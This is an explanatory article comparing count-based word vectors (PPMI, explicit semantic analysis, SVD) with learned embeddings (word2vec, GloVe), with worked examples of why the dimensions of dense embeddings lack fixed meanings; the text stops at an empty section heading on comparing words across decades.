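# The interpretability cost of learned word embeddings compared with count-based word vectors

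## What are count-based and predictive word vectors?

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word so that a program can compute how similar it is in meaning to other words. A program can't tell from spelling that *car* and *automobile* mean nearly the same thing, but if their vectors are similar, it can detect the similarity with simple arithmetic.

Researchers build word vectors from large collections of text in two main ways. A count-based vector records how often a word occurs near each of many other words, or in each of many documents, usually with some reweighting. To learn a predictive embedding, a program starts with random numbers and adjusts them until they can be used to predict well which words occur together. The usual labels, "count" and "predict", come from *Don’t count, predict!* (Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski, 2014), an early large comparison of the two approaches.

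Predictive embeddings are also harder to interpret than simple count-based vectors, and this is the interpretability cost of learned embeddings. Each dimension of a simple count-based vector corresponds to something with a name, so one number might be the count for *pie*. A predictive embedding has a few hundred dimensions, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025) write in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that these "don't have a clear interpretation".

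Count-based and predictive word vectors both rely on the distributional hypothesis that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated it in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with *ongchoi*, a word unfamiliar to most English speakers. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, goes well over rice and has leaves that suit salty sauces will guess that it is a leafy green, because spinach and chard appear in similar contexts. A program can make the same guess by counting the words that appear near ongchoi and comparing the counts with those for other words.

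### Counting contexts

The counting starts with a choice of window, say four words to the left and four to the right. The program moves through the text and, for each word, notes every other word inside the window. The notes go into a table with one row per word and one column per context word. Here is a small corner of such a table, with counts that Jurafsky and Martin give from Wikipedia text:

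| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

Each row of the table is a word vector. A full table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 columns. Most words never occur near most other words, so the vectors are sparse, meaning that nearly all their entries are zero.

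Raw counts make poor vectors, mainly because common words swamp everything else. Nearly every noun occurs near *the*, and a large count in that column reveals almost nothing about the noun. The standard remedy is to ask how much more often a word and a context occur together than chance would predict. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) expresses this as a logarithm. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, define it as

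PMI(w,c) = log [ #(w,c) · |D| / ( #(w) · #(c) ) ]

where #(w,c) is the number of times word w occurs with context c, #(w) and #(c) are the totals for each of them, and |D| is the number of word-context pairs in the whole collection.

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 word-context pairs. A given word appears in 100 of them, a given context in 50, and the two appear together in 20. If they were independent, they would be expected to appear together 100 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.5 times. The actual count is 40 times that, so the cell's value is log₂(40) ≈ 5.3.

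Pairs that never occur together cause trouble, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Positive PMI, or PPMI, deals with this by replacing every negative value with zero:

PPMI(w,c) = max( PMI(w,c), 0 )

If the five columns shown above were the whole collection, *information* with *data*, which has the largest count (3982), would have a PPMI of only about 0.09, because both words are so frequent there that chance explains nearly all of their co-occurrences. *Strawberry* with *sugar*, which has a count of only 19, would have a PPMI of about 5.5.

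PPMI is known to give too much weight to rare contexts. Suppose a context occurs only once in the collection of 10,000 pairs, and that occurrence is with our word. Its PMI is log₂(100) ≈ 6.6, higher than the value for the context that occurred with the word 20 times. As Levy and colleagues point out, a word's top contexts are therefore often extremely rare words, which may not appear at all in the vectors of words with similar meanings. This affects anyone trying to interpret a vector by its largest entries.

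The columns need not be words. Gerard Salton and colleagues built the first systems of this kind for document search, and there each column was a document. Turney and Pantel (2010), in *From Frequency to Meaning*, a survey of the count-based tradition, describe the underlying simplification as a "bag of words": a document becomes a tally of the words in it, and their order drops out. A document with two *a*'s, one *b* and three *c*'s becomes the vector ⟨2, 1, 3⟩. Two documents with similar tallies are probably about similar things. Scott Deerwester and colleagues observed in 1990 that one can read the same table the other way, by rows, and so compare words by the documents they occur in. (Explicit semantic analysis, or ESA, does this with Wikipedia articles as the documents.)

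Deerwester and colleagues also compressed the table. Their method, latent semantic analysis, uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a table M into three matrices, M = U · Σ · Vᵀ. Σ has non-zero numbers only on its diagonal, in decreasing order, and they measure how much each new dimension contributes to the table. Keeping only the first d of these numbers gives the d-dimensional approximation of M with the smallest total squared error. The rows of U_d · Σ_d then serve as the word vectors. Baroni and colleagues used SVD to compress tables with 300,000 context words to between 200 and 500 dimensions.

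Count-based vectors are not always readable. A PPMI vector has explicit dimensions, each of which stands for one context word. After SVD, each dimension is a weighted mixture of all the old ones, so it no longer stands for a single word. The compressed vector is still count-based, but it is dense (nearly all its numbers are non-zero), and its dimensions are as nameless as those of a trained vector.

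### Predicting contexts

The best-known predictive embeddings come from word2vec, a program that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes its most studied training method, skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS).

SGNS learns to tell whether two words appeared near each other in a text or were paired at random. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the phrase is "tablespoon of apricot jam, a", the target word is *apricot*, and the window is two words on each side. This gives four true pairs: *apricot* with *tablespoon*, *of*, *jam* and *a*. For each true pair, the program draws k words at random from the vocabulary, such as *aardvark* and *seven*, and pairs them with *apricot* as false examples.

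Every word has two vectors for this purpose, one for its role as target and one for its role as context, and both begin as random numbers. To judge a pair, the program takes the dot product w·c, which means multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results. It then squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1 with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible for each true pair (w,c) and its k random contexts c₁ to c_k:

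log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·c₁) + … + log σ(−w·c_k)

The first term grows when the true pair has a high dot product, and the others grow when the false pairs have low dot products. Each training step therefore shifts the vector of *apricot* a little towards the context vector of *jam* and a little away from that of *aardvark*. The size of the shift depends on the size of the error, so if the program already gives *jam* a probability of 0.99, the vectors barely move. After billions of steps, words with similar contexts have shifted in similar ways and end up close together. The program then keeps the vectors and discards the yes-or-no classifier, which was only needed to train them.

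Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 random words per true pair for small collections and 2 to 5 for large ones. They draw these words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so rare words come up somewhat more often than their share of the text. They also skip many occurrences of very common words such as *the*. An optimised version on a single machine could process more than 100 billion words in a day, and this speed largely explains why the method spread. The program never builds a table of counts, but SGNS approximates one with cells equal to PMI minus log k.

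GloVe, short for Global Vectors, is the other widely used set of learned word vectors, and it does build the table. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, start from the words *ice* and *steam*. In a collection of 6 billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as probable near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times. For *water*, which goes with both, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, the ratio is close to 1. Ratios of probabilities, they argue, separate the informative contexts from the uninformative ones better than the probabilities do. If the dot product of a word and a context matches the logarithm of their co-occurrence, then the difference between two word vectors will match the logarithm of such a ratio. That leads to the equation that GloVe tries to satisfy for every pair that occurs at all:

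w·c + b_w + b_c ≈ log #(w,c)

Here b_w and b_c are single numbers, one per word and one per context, that account for some words being more frequent than others. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides, weighting each pair by (#(w,c)/100)^(3/4) up to a count of 100 and by 1 above that. A pair that occurs once therefore gets about 3% of the weight of a pair that occurs a hundred times.

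GloVe is a count-based method by its inputs, and some authors class it as one, for example in the survey *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025). More often, researchers group it with the predictive embeddings. Levy and colleagues do so for "historical reasons", and the grouping has some justification. GloVe vectors start as random numbers and reach their final form through many small corrections, like those of word2vec, and researchers have treated the two methods as rivals from the start. Pennington and colleagues thought that the count-based and predictive families were "not dramatically different at a fundamental level", since both draw on the same co-occurrence statistics. Grouping GloVe with the predictive embeddings makes sense for the question of interpretability, because its dimensions, like those of word2vec, have no labels.

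Word2vec and GloVe are static, meaning that each word has the same vector in every sentence. Later language models compute a new vector for each occurrence, so *bank* has different vectors in sentences about a river and a loan. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), who trained new GloVe vectors on recent text in *A New Pair of GloVes*, consider static vectors still useful where data or computing power is scarce and in work on interpretability. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses GloVe, word2vec and fastText, a relative of word2vec, to examine how to interpret information that researchers decode from language models.

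### Comparing vectors and testing them

The usual measure of how alike two word vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v,w) = v·w / (|v| · |w|)

The cosine divides the dot product by the two vectors' lengths because frequent words have long count vectors, which a plain dot product would favour. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Raw counts and PPMI values are never negative, so their cosines stay between 0 and 1, whereas cosines between learned vectors can go down to −1. With only the *pie*, *data* and *computer* columns of the table above, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*.

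Two kinds of test are standard for judging a whole set of vectors. The first uses human ratings. People score pairs of words for similarity, and a rank correlation measures how closely the cosines between the word vectors match the order of those scores, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In SimLex-999, which has 999 pairs scored from 0 to 10, *vanish* and *disappear* score 9.8, while *hole* and *agreement* score 0.3. Other sets, such as MEN with its 3,000 pairs, measure relatedness instead. *Coffee* and *cup*, for example, are closely related but hardly similar. In tests by Carlson and colleagues, the original 300-dimensional GloVe vectors reach a correlation of 0.74 on MEN but only 0.37 on SimLex-999, probably because sharing contexts is a better sign that words belong to the same topic than that they mean the same thing.

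The second kind of test uses analogies, such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?" The program takes the vector for *Berlin*, subtracts *Germany*, adds *France*, and looks for the nearest word, leaving out the three in the question. Only *Paris* counts as correct. The most common set has 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 concern meaning and the rest grammar (*quick* is to *quickly* as *slow* is to *slowly*). With the same GloVe vectors, the program answers about 72% of them correctly. Scores from different studies need some care when compared, because the test is harder when there are more candidate words. Baroni and colleagues searched among 300,000 words, while Mikolov and colleagues searched among 700,000 or a million.

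Neither test evaluates individual dimensions, so a set of vectors can score well or badly on both whether or not its dimensions are interpretable.

### Three things to interpret

"Interpretable" can mean several things when the object is a word vector, and arguments about it easily slide from one to another.

Most research examines one dimension at a time. A person lists the words with the highest values on it and judges whether they have anything in common. *Sparser is better* (Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué, 2023) gives examples for the word *mint*. In word2vec, the top words on its strongest dimension are *scalar*, *tablespoon*, *vesicular* and *dystrophy*, which have no obvious connection, and the same dimension is also the strongest for *insulin* and *oxygen*. In SINr, a method that builds sparse vectors from groups of words that occur together, the top words on the strongest dimension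 of *mint* are *tbsp*, *oregano*, *diced* and *dijon*, which all relate to cooking.

A person may instead want to understand one word's whole vector. Guillot and colleagues call this vector-level interpretability and define it as a speaker's capacity to make sense of all of a word's active dimensions together. This is harder to achieve. The next two SINr dimensions for *mint* concern guitars (*Gibson*, *Ibanez*) and coins (*minted*, *coinages*). A person can still form a picture of the word from three dimensions, but nobody can from several hundred, even if each one is clear. Guillot and colleagues suggest aiming for about ten active dimensions, drawing on psychological experiments about how many features people produce for a concept or hold in memory.

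The last possibility is to explain why two words, or two texts, received a particular similarity score. With explicit dimensions, the arithmetic provides the explanation, because the dot product is a sum with one term per named column. In the three-column example, *data* supplies about 55% of the dot product between *digital* and *information*, *computer* about 45%, and *pie* practically nothing. The dot product of two dense vectors is also a sum, but its terms have no names. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) survey this problem for whole texts in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*. They note that a similarity score depends on the interaction of two inputs, so the usual tools for explaining a decision about a single input do not work. They consider the old bag-of-words features very transparent here, but such features fail to match paraphrases and do relatively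 poorly on standard benchmarks.

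## What can a person read in a count-based vector?

In a count-based vector with explicit dimensions, a person can see which contexts a word occurs in and which of those contexts make it similar to another word. Like the dot product, the cosine is a sum with one term per dimension:

cos(v,w) = v₁w₁ / (|v||w|) + v₂w₂ / (|v||w|) + … + vₙwₙ / (|v||w|)

Suppose there are only four contexts, and *dog* and *cat* have these counts:

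| | fur | vet | bark | engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| cat | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| product | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| share of the cosine | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The products add up to 10 and the vectors have lengths √17 and √13, so the cosine is 10/√221 ≈ 0.67. *Fur* accounts for 40% of this and *vet* for 60%.

*Bark* has a share of zero, but it lowers the cosine because it makes the vector for *dog* longer without adding to the sum. Deleting that column would raise the cosine to 0.98. A full explanation of the 0.67 therefore includes both the shares and *bark*, the main thing that *dog* has and *cat* lacks. *Engine* is zero for both words and has no effect.

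Each term's share of the sum can be given as a percentage because counts and PPMI values are never negative, so no term can cancel another. In vectors with negative numbers, some terms reduce the sum, so the positive terms alone can total more than 100% of it.

### Wikipedia articles as dimensions

A dimension can also stand for something larger than a context word. In *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2007), Gabrilovich and Markovitch introduced explicit semantic analysis (ESA), in which each dimension is a Wikipedia article. They called it "explicit" to contrast it with latent semantic analysis, whose compressed dimensions have no names. Their *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing* (2014) describes ESA in more detail.

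They started from a November 2005 copy of the English Wikipedia, which had 910,989 articles. Many of these made poor dimensions, so they dropped very short articles, articles with few links, and pages about specific dates. The remaining 171,332 articles became the dimensions.

Next, a program gives every word a weight in every article. The weight is a version of TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency:

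weight(t,d) = (1 + log count(t,d)) · log( n / df(t) )

Here count(t,d) is the number of times word t occurs in article d, n is the number of articles, and df(t) is the number of articles that contain t. The weight is zero if the word doesn't occur in the article. The first factor grows slowly with repetition, and the second is large for words that occur in few articles. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs ten times in an article gets a weight of about 17 if 1,000 articles contain it, but only about 1.8 if 100,000 do. The program then rescales the weights so that long articles have no advantage.

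The result is an inverted index that lists, for each word, the articles that contain it, with their weights. That list is the word's vector. For very common words, the lists are too long and mostly noise, so the program sorts each list by weight and cuts it off where the weights level out. This shortened the list for *link* from 106,988 articles to 838, and the list for *number* from 52,244 to 1,360. The program shortened the lists of only 4,866 out of 296,157 words.

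ESA represents a longer text by averaging the vectors of its words, which partly resolves ambiguous words. *Mouse* has high weights for articles about rodents and computing, and *screen* has high weights for articles about window screens and computer screens. In "I purchased a mouse and a screen", the computing articles rank highest because both words give them weight.

The output is easy to inspect. For the headline "Bernanke takes charge", the articles with high weights include *Ben Bernanke*, *Federal Reserve*, *Alan Greenspan* and *Monetarism*, although the headline contains no words about banks or money. The phrases "scientific article" and "journal publication" have no word in common, but their top 20 articles share *Scientific journal*, *Nature (journal)*, *Academic publication*, *Science (journal)* and *Peer review*. Some labels require background knowledge. *RFID*, one of the top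 ten articles for "Wal-Mart supply chain goes real time", makes sense only to a reader who knows that Wal-Mart tracks its stock with radio tags.

Gabrilovich and Markovitch tested ESA against human ratings. On 353 pairs of nouns, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ratings, compared with 0.56 for latent semantic analysis. On 1,225 pairs of short news items from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the linear correlations were 0.72 and 0.60. The method with readable dimensions had a large lead, but the two methods had been trained on different text. Gabrilovich and Markovitch took the figures for latent semantic analysis from two earlier publications, one of which used another encyclopedia and the other a set of news documents. ESA's lead may therefore come partly from Wikipedia's size and quality, as well as from the use of named articles.

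### Do the articles have to be concepts?

*The ESA retrieval model revisited* (Anderka and Stein, 2009) rejects the "concept hypothesis", its name for the idea that ESA succeeds because each article describes one distinct concept. Experiments in a companion paper, *Collection-Relative Representations* (Stein and Anderka, 2009), show why the hypothesis doesn't hold.

They kept the ESA procedure and replaced the Wikipedia articles with other things. In one version, they merged articles at random in groups of ten, so that each dimension covered ten unrelated topics. In another, the dimensions were Reuters news stories, and in a third they were lists of random numbers. They used the same 50 Australian news items as before. Because that is a very small collection, they also used TREC-8, a standard search test with 528,155 documents and 50 queries. The TREC-8 measure is mean average precision,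 which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results. These are the scores with 10,000 dimensions:

| Dimensions | News items (correlation) | TREC-8 (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain word overlap) | 0.717 | 0.110 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.784 | 0.160 |
| Merged Wikipedia articles | 0.767 | 0.168 |
| Reuters stories | 0.795 | 0.164 |
| Wikipedia articles, no IDF | 0.724 | 0.141 |
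| Random numbers, no IDF | 0.716 | 0.132 |

Merged articles did about as well as separate ones, and news stories did slightly better than the encyclopedia.

Some algebra makes this less surprising. Let A be the ESA table, with words as rows and articles as columns, and let d₁ and d₂ be two texts, written as lists of word weights. Their ESA vectors are Aᵀd₁ and Aᵀd₂, and the dot product of these is

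(Aᵀd₁)·(Aᵀd₂) = d₁ᵀ (AAᵀ) d₂

The matrix AAᵀ has one cell for each pair of words, and its value is large when both words have high weights in the same articles. ESA therefore compares texts using word co-occurrence, which any collection can supply if related words appear together in it. Merging ten articles keeps all the real co-occurrences and adds some accidental ones.

With random numbers, AAᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so each word matches only itself and ESA reduces to plain word overlap. This fits the nearly equal scores on the news items, 0.716 and 0.717, but doesn't explain why random numbers beat plain overlap on TREC-8.

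Stein and Anderka overstate slightly when they write that random vectors do "an equally good job". On the news items, random vectors add nothing to plain overlap. The baseline also lacks the IDF weighting that the better versions use, so the table can't separate IDF's contribution to the gain from Wikipedia's. For single words, random dimensions would be useless, because any two different words would have a similarity close to zero. Anderka and Stein later developed a more general theory with Thomas Gottron in *Insights into explicit semantic analysis* (2011), using a probabilistic model of term weights to work out how the collection's size and make-up affect the similarities.

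Someone who wants to read the vectors can use clean, readable articles as dimensions and lose little or no accuracy compared with merged ones. But high accuracy is no evidence that the labels are meaningful, since a version with ten unrelated titles on every dimension scores about as well.

### Analogies with readable vectors

ESA came before word2vec, which appeared in 2013. Word2vec's most striking result was that simple arithmetic on its vectors could solve analogies, and one could reasonably assume that this ability came from the training. *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) tested whether explicit vectors could do the same.

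Both kinds of vector came from the same text, about 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. The dense vectors came from SGNS and had 600 dimensions. The explicit vectors had roughly 758,000 dimensions and held PPMI values for the two words on each side. Each context word had a separate dimension for each position, so *majesty* just before a word and *majesty* two places before it were different contexts.

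They first rewrote the arithmetic. To answer "*a* is to *a\** as *b* is to what?", the usual method looks for the word x with the highest cosine to b − a + a\*. If all word vectors have length 1, this gives the same answer as looking for the x that maximises

cos(x,b) − cos(x,a) + cos(x,a\*)

So the method looks for a word that is similar to *b* and *a\** and different from *a*. Every term is a similarity between two words, and in an explicit vector space a person can break that similarity down by context.

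The rewritten form also exposed a weakness. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the answer should be *Iraq*, but both kinds of vector gave *Mosul*, a large Iraqi city. With explicit vectors, the similarities were:

| Similarity | Iraq | Mosul |
|---|---|---|
| to England (added) | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| to Baghdad (added) | 0.206 | 0.244 |
| to London (subtracted) | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| result | 0.217 | 0.244 |

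*Iraq* is much more like *England* in relative terms, because both are countries, but these numbers are so small that the similarity to *Baghdad* decides the result. Levy and Goldberg therefore multiplied and divided instead of adding and subtracting:

cos(x,b) · cos(x,a\*) / ( cos(x,a) + 0.001 )

The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. With this rule, *Iraq* scores 0.259 and *Mosul* 0.236.

They then ran both rules on two sets of analogies. One was the common set that mixes questions about meaning and grammar, known as the Google set, and the other was a set of 8,000 purely grammatical questions from Microsoft Research (MSR). The percentages of correct answers were:

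| Scoring | Vectors | MSR | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | explicit | 29.0% | 45.1% |
| Additive | SGNS | 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Multiplicative | explicit | 56.8% | 68.2% |
| Multiplicative | SGNS | 59.1% | 66.7% |

Explicit vectors scored far below learned embeddings with the additive rule, but with the multiplicative rule they nearly caught up on one test set and pulled slightly ahead on the other. The vectors were the same in both cases, so most of the apparent gap came from the scoring rule. Levy and Goldberg argue that explicit vectors suffer more under addition because each aspect of a word's meaning depends on its own set of contexts, and these sets differ a lot in size and weight. On a third test, which asks for a ranking of given word pairs and needs no search through the vocabulary, both kinds of vector scored about 38.5% even with the additive rule.

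Levy and Goldberg (2014) concluded that training preserves patterns already in the co-occurrence counts rather than discovering new ones. The analogy results support this for the kinds of relation tested. They are less decisive about which vectors are better in general, a question Levy and colleagues took up a year later with more careful tuning.

The two kinds of vector had similar totals but did not always get the same questions right. Across the two sets, both were right on 53.6% of the questions and both were wrong on 23.8%. Only SGNS was right on about 11%, and only the explicit vectors were right on slightly more. Explicit vectors were better at geography, correctly answering 92.7% of the questions about the world's capitals, against 77.6% for SGNS. They were worse at family relations such as *king* and *queen* (60.1% against 76.5%) and at past tenses (48.9% against 65.8%).

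Very common words caused some of the errors on verbs. On the past-tense questions, the program with explicit vectors wrongly answered *who* 138 times and *and* 49 times, which together made up 23.4% of its mistakes. With SGNS, it never gave either answer. *And* has non-zero values on 474,234 dimensions, so it shares contexts with almost every other word.

### Reading the contexts that two words share

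The last part of the study uses the names directly. Levy and Goldberg took pairs of words that have some aspect of meaning in common, multiplied their explicit vectors position by position, and listed the contexts with the largest products. This is the same calculation as for *dog* and *cat*, applied to real vectors. Here are some of the top contexts:

| Pair | Intended aspect | Top shared contexts |
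|---|---|---|
| woman, queen | female | estrid, ketevan, adeliza, nzinga |
| queen, king | royalty | savang, uncrowned, sisowath, majesty |
| yen, ruble | currency | devalue, banknote, denominated, pegged |
| berlin, canberra | capital city | hotshots, embassy, consulate-general, meetups |
| taller, tallest | height | regnans, skyscraper, 6'4, burj |

A person who saw only the four words listed for currencies could guess what *yen* and *ruble* have in common. Capital cities have embassies and consulates, and *burj* presumably comes from the names of towers in the Gulf. No comparable list exists for SGNS vectors.

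The other lists are harder to interpret. *Estrid*, *Ketevan* and *Adeliza* are names of queens and other royal women, and few readers will recognise them. They rank high because PMI favours rare contexts. When Levy and Goldberg sorted the contexts shared by *woman* and *queen* by frequency, *she*, *her* and many ordinary women's names came up. The resulting list is much easier to understand, but it no longer shows which contexts contribute most to the score. *Hotshots*, the top context for the two capitals, is hard to explain under either ordering.

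### Too many dimensions to read

The examples so far show only the top few entries of each vector. In the same study, words have an average of 1,595 non-zero dimensions and a median of 415, with a few very common words raising the average. *King* has 51,409, which would take over 14 hours to read at one context per second. Each entry is clear on its own, but a vector this long has no vector-level interpretability.

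People usually read only the entries with the highest values in a count-based vector, but these can be an odd sample. The top three contexts for *king* are *tut*, *jeongjo* and *adulyadej*. All are names of monarchs, so they point to the right meaning, but they aren't the first words a person would use to describe a king.

Levy and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which they borrowed from word2vec. When the program computes PMI, it raises the count of each context to the power 0.75 before turning the counts into probabilities:

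P(c) = #(c)^0.75 / Σ #(c′)^0.75

This makes rare contexts look more probable than they are, which lowers their PMI. In the earlier example, a context seen once had a higher PMI with our word (6.6) than one that occurred with it 20 times (5.3). Suppose the 10,000 pairs in that collection come from 100 contexts that occur 50 times each and 5,000 that occur once. Smoothing then changes the PMI of the context seen once to about 6.1 and that of the other to about 6.2, reversing their order. A simpler remedy is to discard rare events before computing anything. In *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) ignored any pairing of a word and a grammatical context that occurred fewer than 20 times.

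Neither remedy helps when two context words mean the same thing. In an explicit vector, *vet* and *veterinarian* are separate dimensions, just as *vet* and *engine* are. Suppose that in our small example the writers who mention dogs say *vet* and those who mention cats say *veterinarian*. *Vet* then no longer contributes its six points, *fur* is the only shared context left, and the cosine falls from 0.67 to 0.27, even though only the choice of words has changed.

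Real vectors contain many such splits. The top contexts shared by *yen* and *ruble* include both *banknote* and *banknotes*, and those shared by *Germany* and *Australia* include *emigrate*, *emigrates* and *emigrated* as three dimensions. This makes the vectors repetitive to read as well as less accurate. Murphy and colleagues point out that SVD tends to merge synonyms and inflected forms into common dimensions, which PPMI alone cannot do. However, this merging also removes the dimensions' names.

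Another option is to count only the contexts that describe something. Strudel, a count-based model that Marco Baroni, Brian Murphy and others published in 2010, extracts the properties of a concept from text. Its strongest properties for *motorbike* are, in order, *ride*, *rider*, *sidecar*, *park*, *road*, *helmet*, *collision*, *vehicle*, *car* and *moped*. Someone who didn't know the word could work out roughly what a motorbike is from this list. The list also resembles what people produce when psychologists ask them for the properties of a concrete concept. Their combined answers usually contain about 10 to 20 properties.

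So a count-based model can produce a short description that makes sense as a whole, if its designers build it for that purpose. But its labels are still words, and Murphy and colleagues note that Strudel does not deal with synonyms or with labels that have several meanings. *Ride* and *rider* take up two places for what is nearly one property, and *park* could mean either a place to go on a motorbike or the act of parking it.

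## Why do the dimensions of a dense vector have no fixed meaning?

Count-based methods assign each dimension to a particular context in advance, whereas SGNS and GloVe learn dense vectors without assigning their dimensions any meaning. They adjust the numbers in the vectors until the dot products between words and contexts fit the co-occurrence data. Infinitely many sets of numbers give the same dot products, and which set training reaches is largely due to chance.

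### The table behind word2vec

*Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) derives the dot products that optimize the SGNS objective, considering one word-context pair at a time.

Over a whole collection, word w and context c occur as a true pair #(w,c) times. The program also draws k random contexts for every true pair. If it draws them in proportion to their frequency (a simplification, since word2vec normally uses the power 3/4), it pairs w with c as a false example about k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| times. With x for the dot product w·c, the part of the training objective that concerns this pair is

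ℓ(x) = #(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · ( #(w) · #(c) / |D| ) · log σ(−x)

This is largest where its slope is zero. The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), so the condition is

#(w,c) · σ(−x) − k · ( #(w) · #(c) / |D| ) · σ(x) = 0

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives

eˣ = #(w,c) · |D| / ( k · #(w) · #(c) )

and taking the logarithm of both sides gives

w·c = PMI(w,c) − log k

In the earlier example, a word and a context occur together 20 times, though chance predicts only 0.5. With k = 5, the program receives this pair 20 times as a true example and about 2.5 times as a false one. The best dot product is ln(20/2.5) = ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The function σ turns this into a probability of 0.89, which is the share of true examples, 20 out of 22.5.

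Let W be the matrix whose rows are all the word vectors, and C the matrix whose rows are all the context vectors. The product W·Cᵀ contains the dot product of every word vector with every context vector, so in the ideal case it is a table of PMI values, each reduced by log k. SGNS therefore factorises a table, as SVD does, and count-based researchers had already used that table for years.

The derivation assumes that every dot product can reach its best value independently of the others, which requires very many dimensions. Levy and Goldberg's collection had 189,533 words and as many contexts, so the table has about 36 billion cells. With 1,000 dimensions, the word and context vectors together contain only about 379 million numbers. Pairs that never occur have a PMI of minus infinity, so a perfect fit is impossible with any number of dimensions. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned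 Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) states that real embeddings always violate the assumption.

With too few dimensions, some dot products can't equal their target values. SGNS gives errors on frequent pairs more weight, so most of the error falls on rare pairs. SVD weights every cell equally. Levy and Goldberg measured how far different vectors were from the optimal value of the SGNS objective. With k = 1, SGNS was 31.4% away with 100 dimensions and 7.4% away with 1,000, while SVD improved only from 26.1% to 24.2%. An uncompressed PPMI table, which has a name for every column, came within 0.0001%. So word2vec's objective doesn't require unnamed dimensions, and the names are lost only when the table is compressed into a few hundred dimensions.

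GloVe's equation also contains the vectors only as dot products. In *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, Freyaldenhoven (2026) describes SGNS and GloVe as two ways of factorising the logarithm of the same co-occurrence ratios, with different weights and offsets.

### Turning the axes

Because the objective depends only on the products w·c, one can change the vectors without changing its value. Take any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace W by WA and C by C(A⁻¹)ᵀ. Then

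(WA) · (C(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W · A · A⁻¹ · Cᵀ = W · Cᵀ

Almost every number in the vectors may change, but every dot product between a word and a context stays the same. The objective therefore has the same value for both versions of the vectors.

If A is a rotation (here including mirror images), the similarities between words also stay the same. A rotation changes the axes but keeps all lengths and angles. Its inverse is its transpose, so W·A·Aᵀ·Wᵀ = W·Wᵀ. The usual similarity and analogy tests use only these similarities, so a rotation doesn't change their scores.

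Suppose that word vectors have two dimensions with clear meanings, the first for animals and the second for vehicles. *Horse* has some of both, since people ride horses. Here are three words before and after a turn of 45°:

| | Original axes | Turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| car | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| horse | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |

The dot product of *dog* and *horse* was 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4 before the turn, and afterward it is 1.41 × 0.71 + 1.41 × 2.12 = 1 + 3 = 4. The dot product of *car* and *horse* is still 2, and that of *dog* and *car* is still 0. But *horse* now has the highest value on the second axis, and *dog* and *car* are tied below it. That axis mixes animals and vehicles, so a person reading its values could not name it.

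Any other rotation of the axes would have worked equally well, and a rotation in 300 dimensions has 44,850 independent angles. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text will usually end with different axes. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of how Sinhala words changed over the centuries, follows earlier work in treating two embeddings as "essentially identical" if a rotation turns one into the other.

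This argument covers only the objective, and the training algorithm could still favour some axes. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, the coordinates of the main vector that runs through the network are in theory as arbitrary as those of a word embedding, but in practice some of them stand out. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales the steps for each coordinate separately. Word2vec doesn't rescale its steps this way. GloVe's training algorithm, AdaGrad, does, so GloVe's axes may not be completely arbitrary. However, the rescaling has no connection with what words mean, so there is no reason to expect it to make an axis readable.

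Unlike the axes of an embedding, the axes of a network's neurons can't be rotated without changing the output, because the network applies a non-linear function to each neuron's value separately. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the neurons in one language model have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

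### Comparing words across decades

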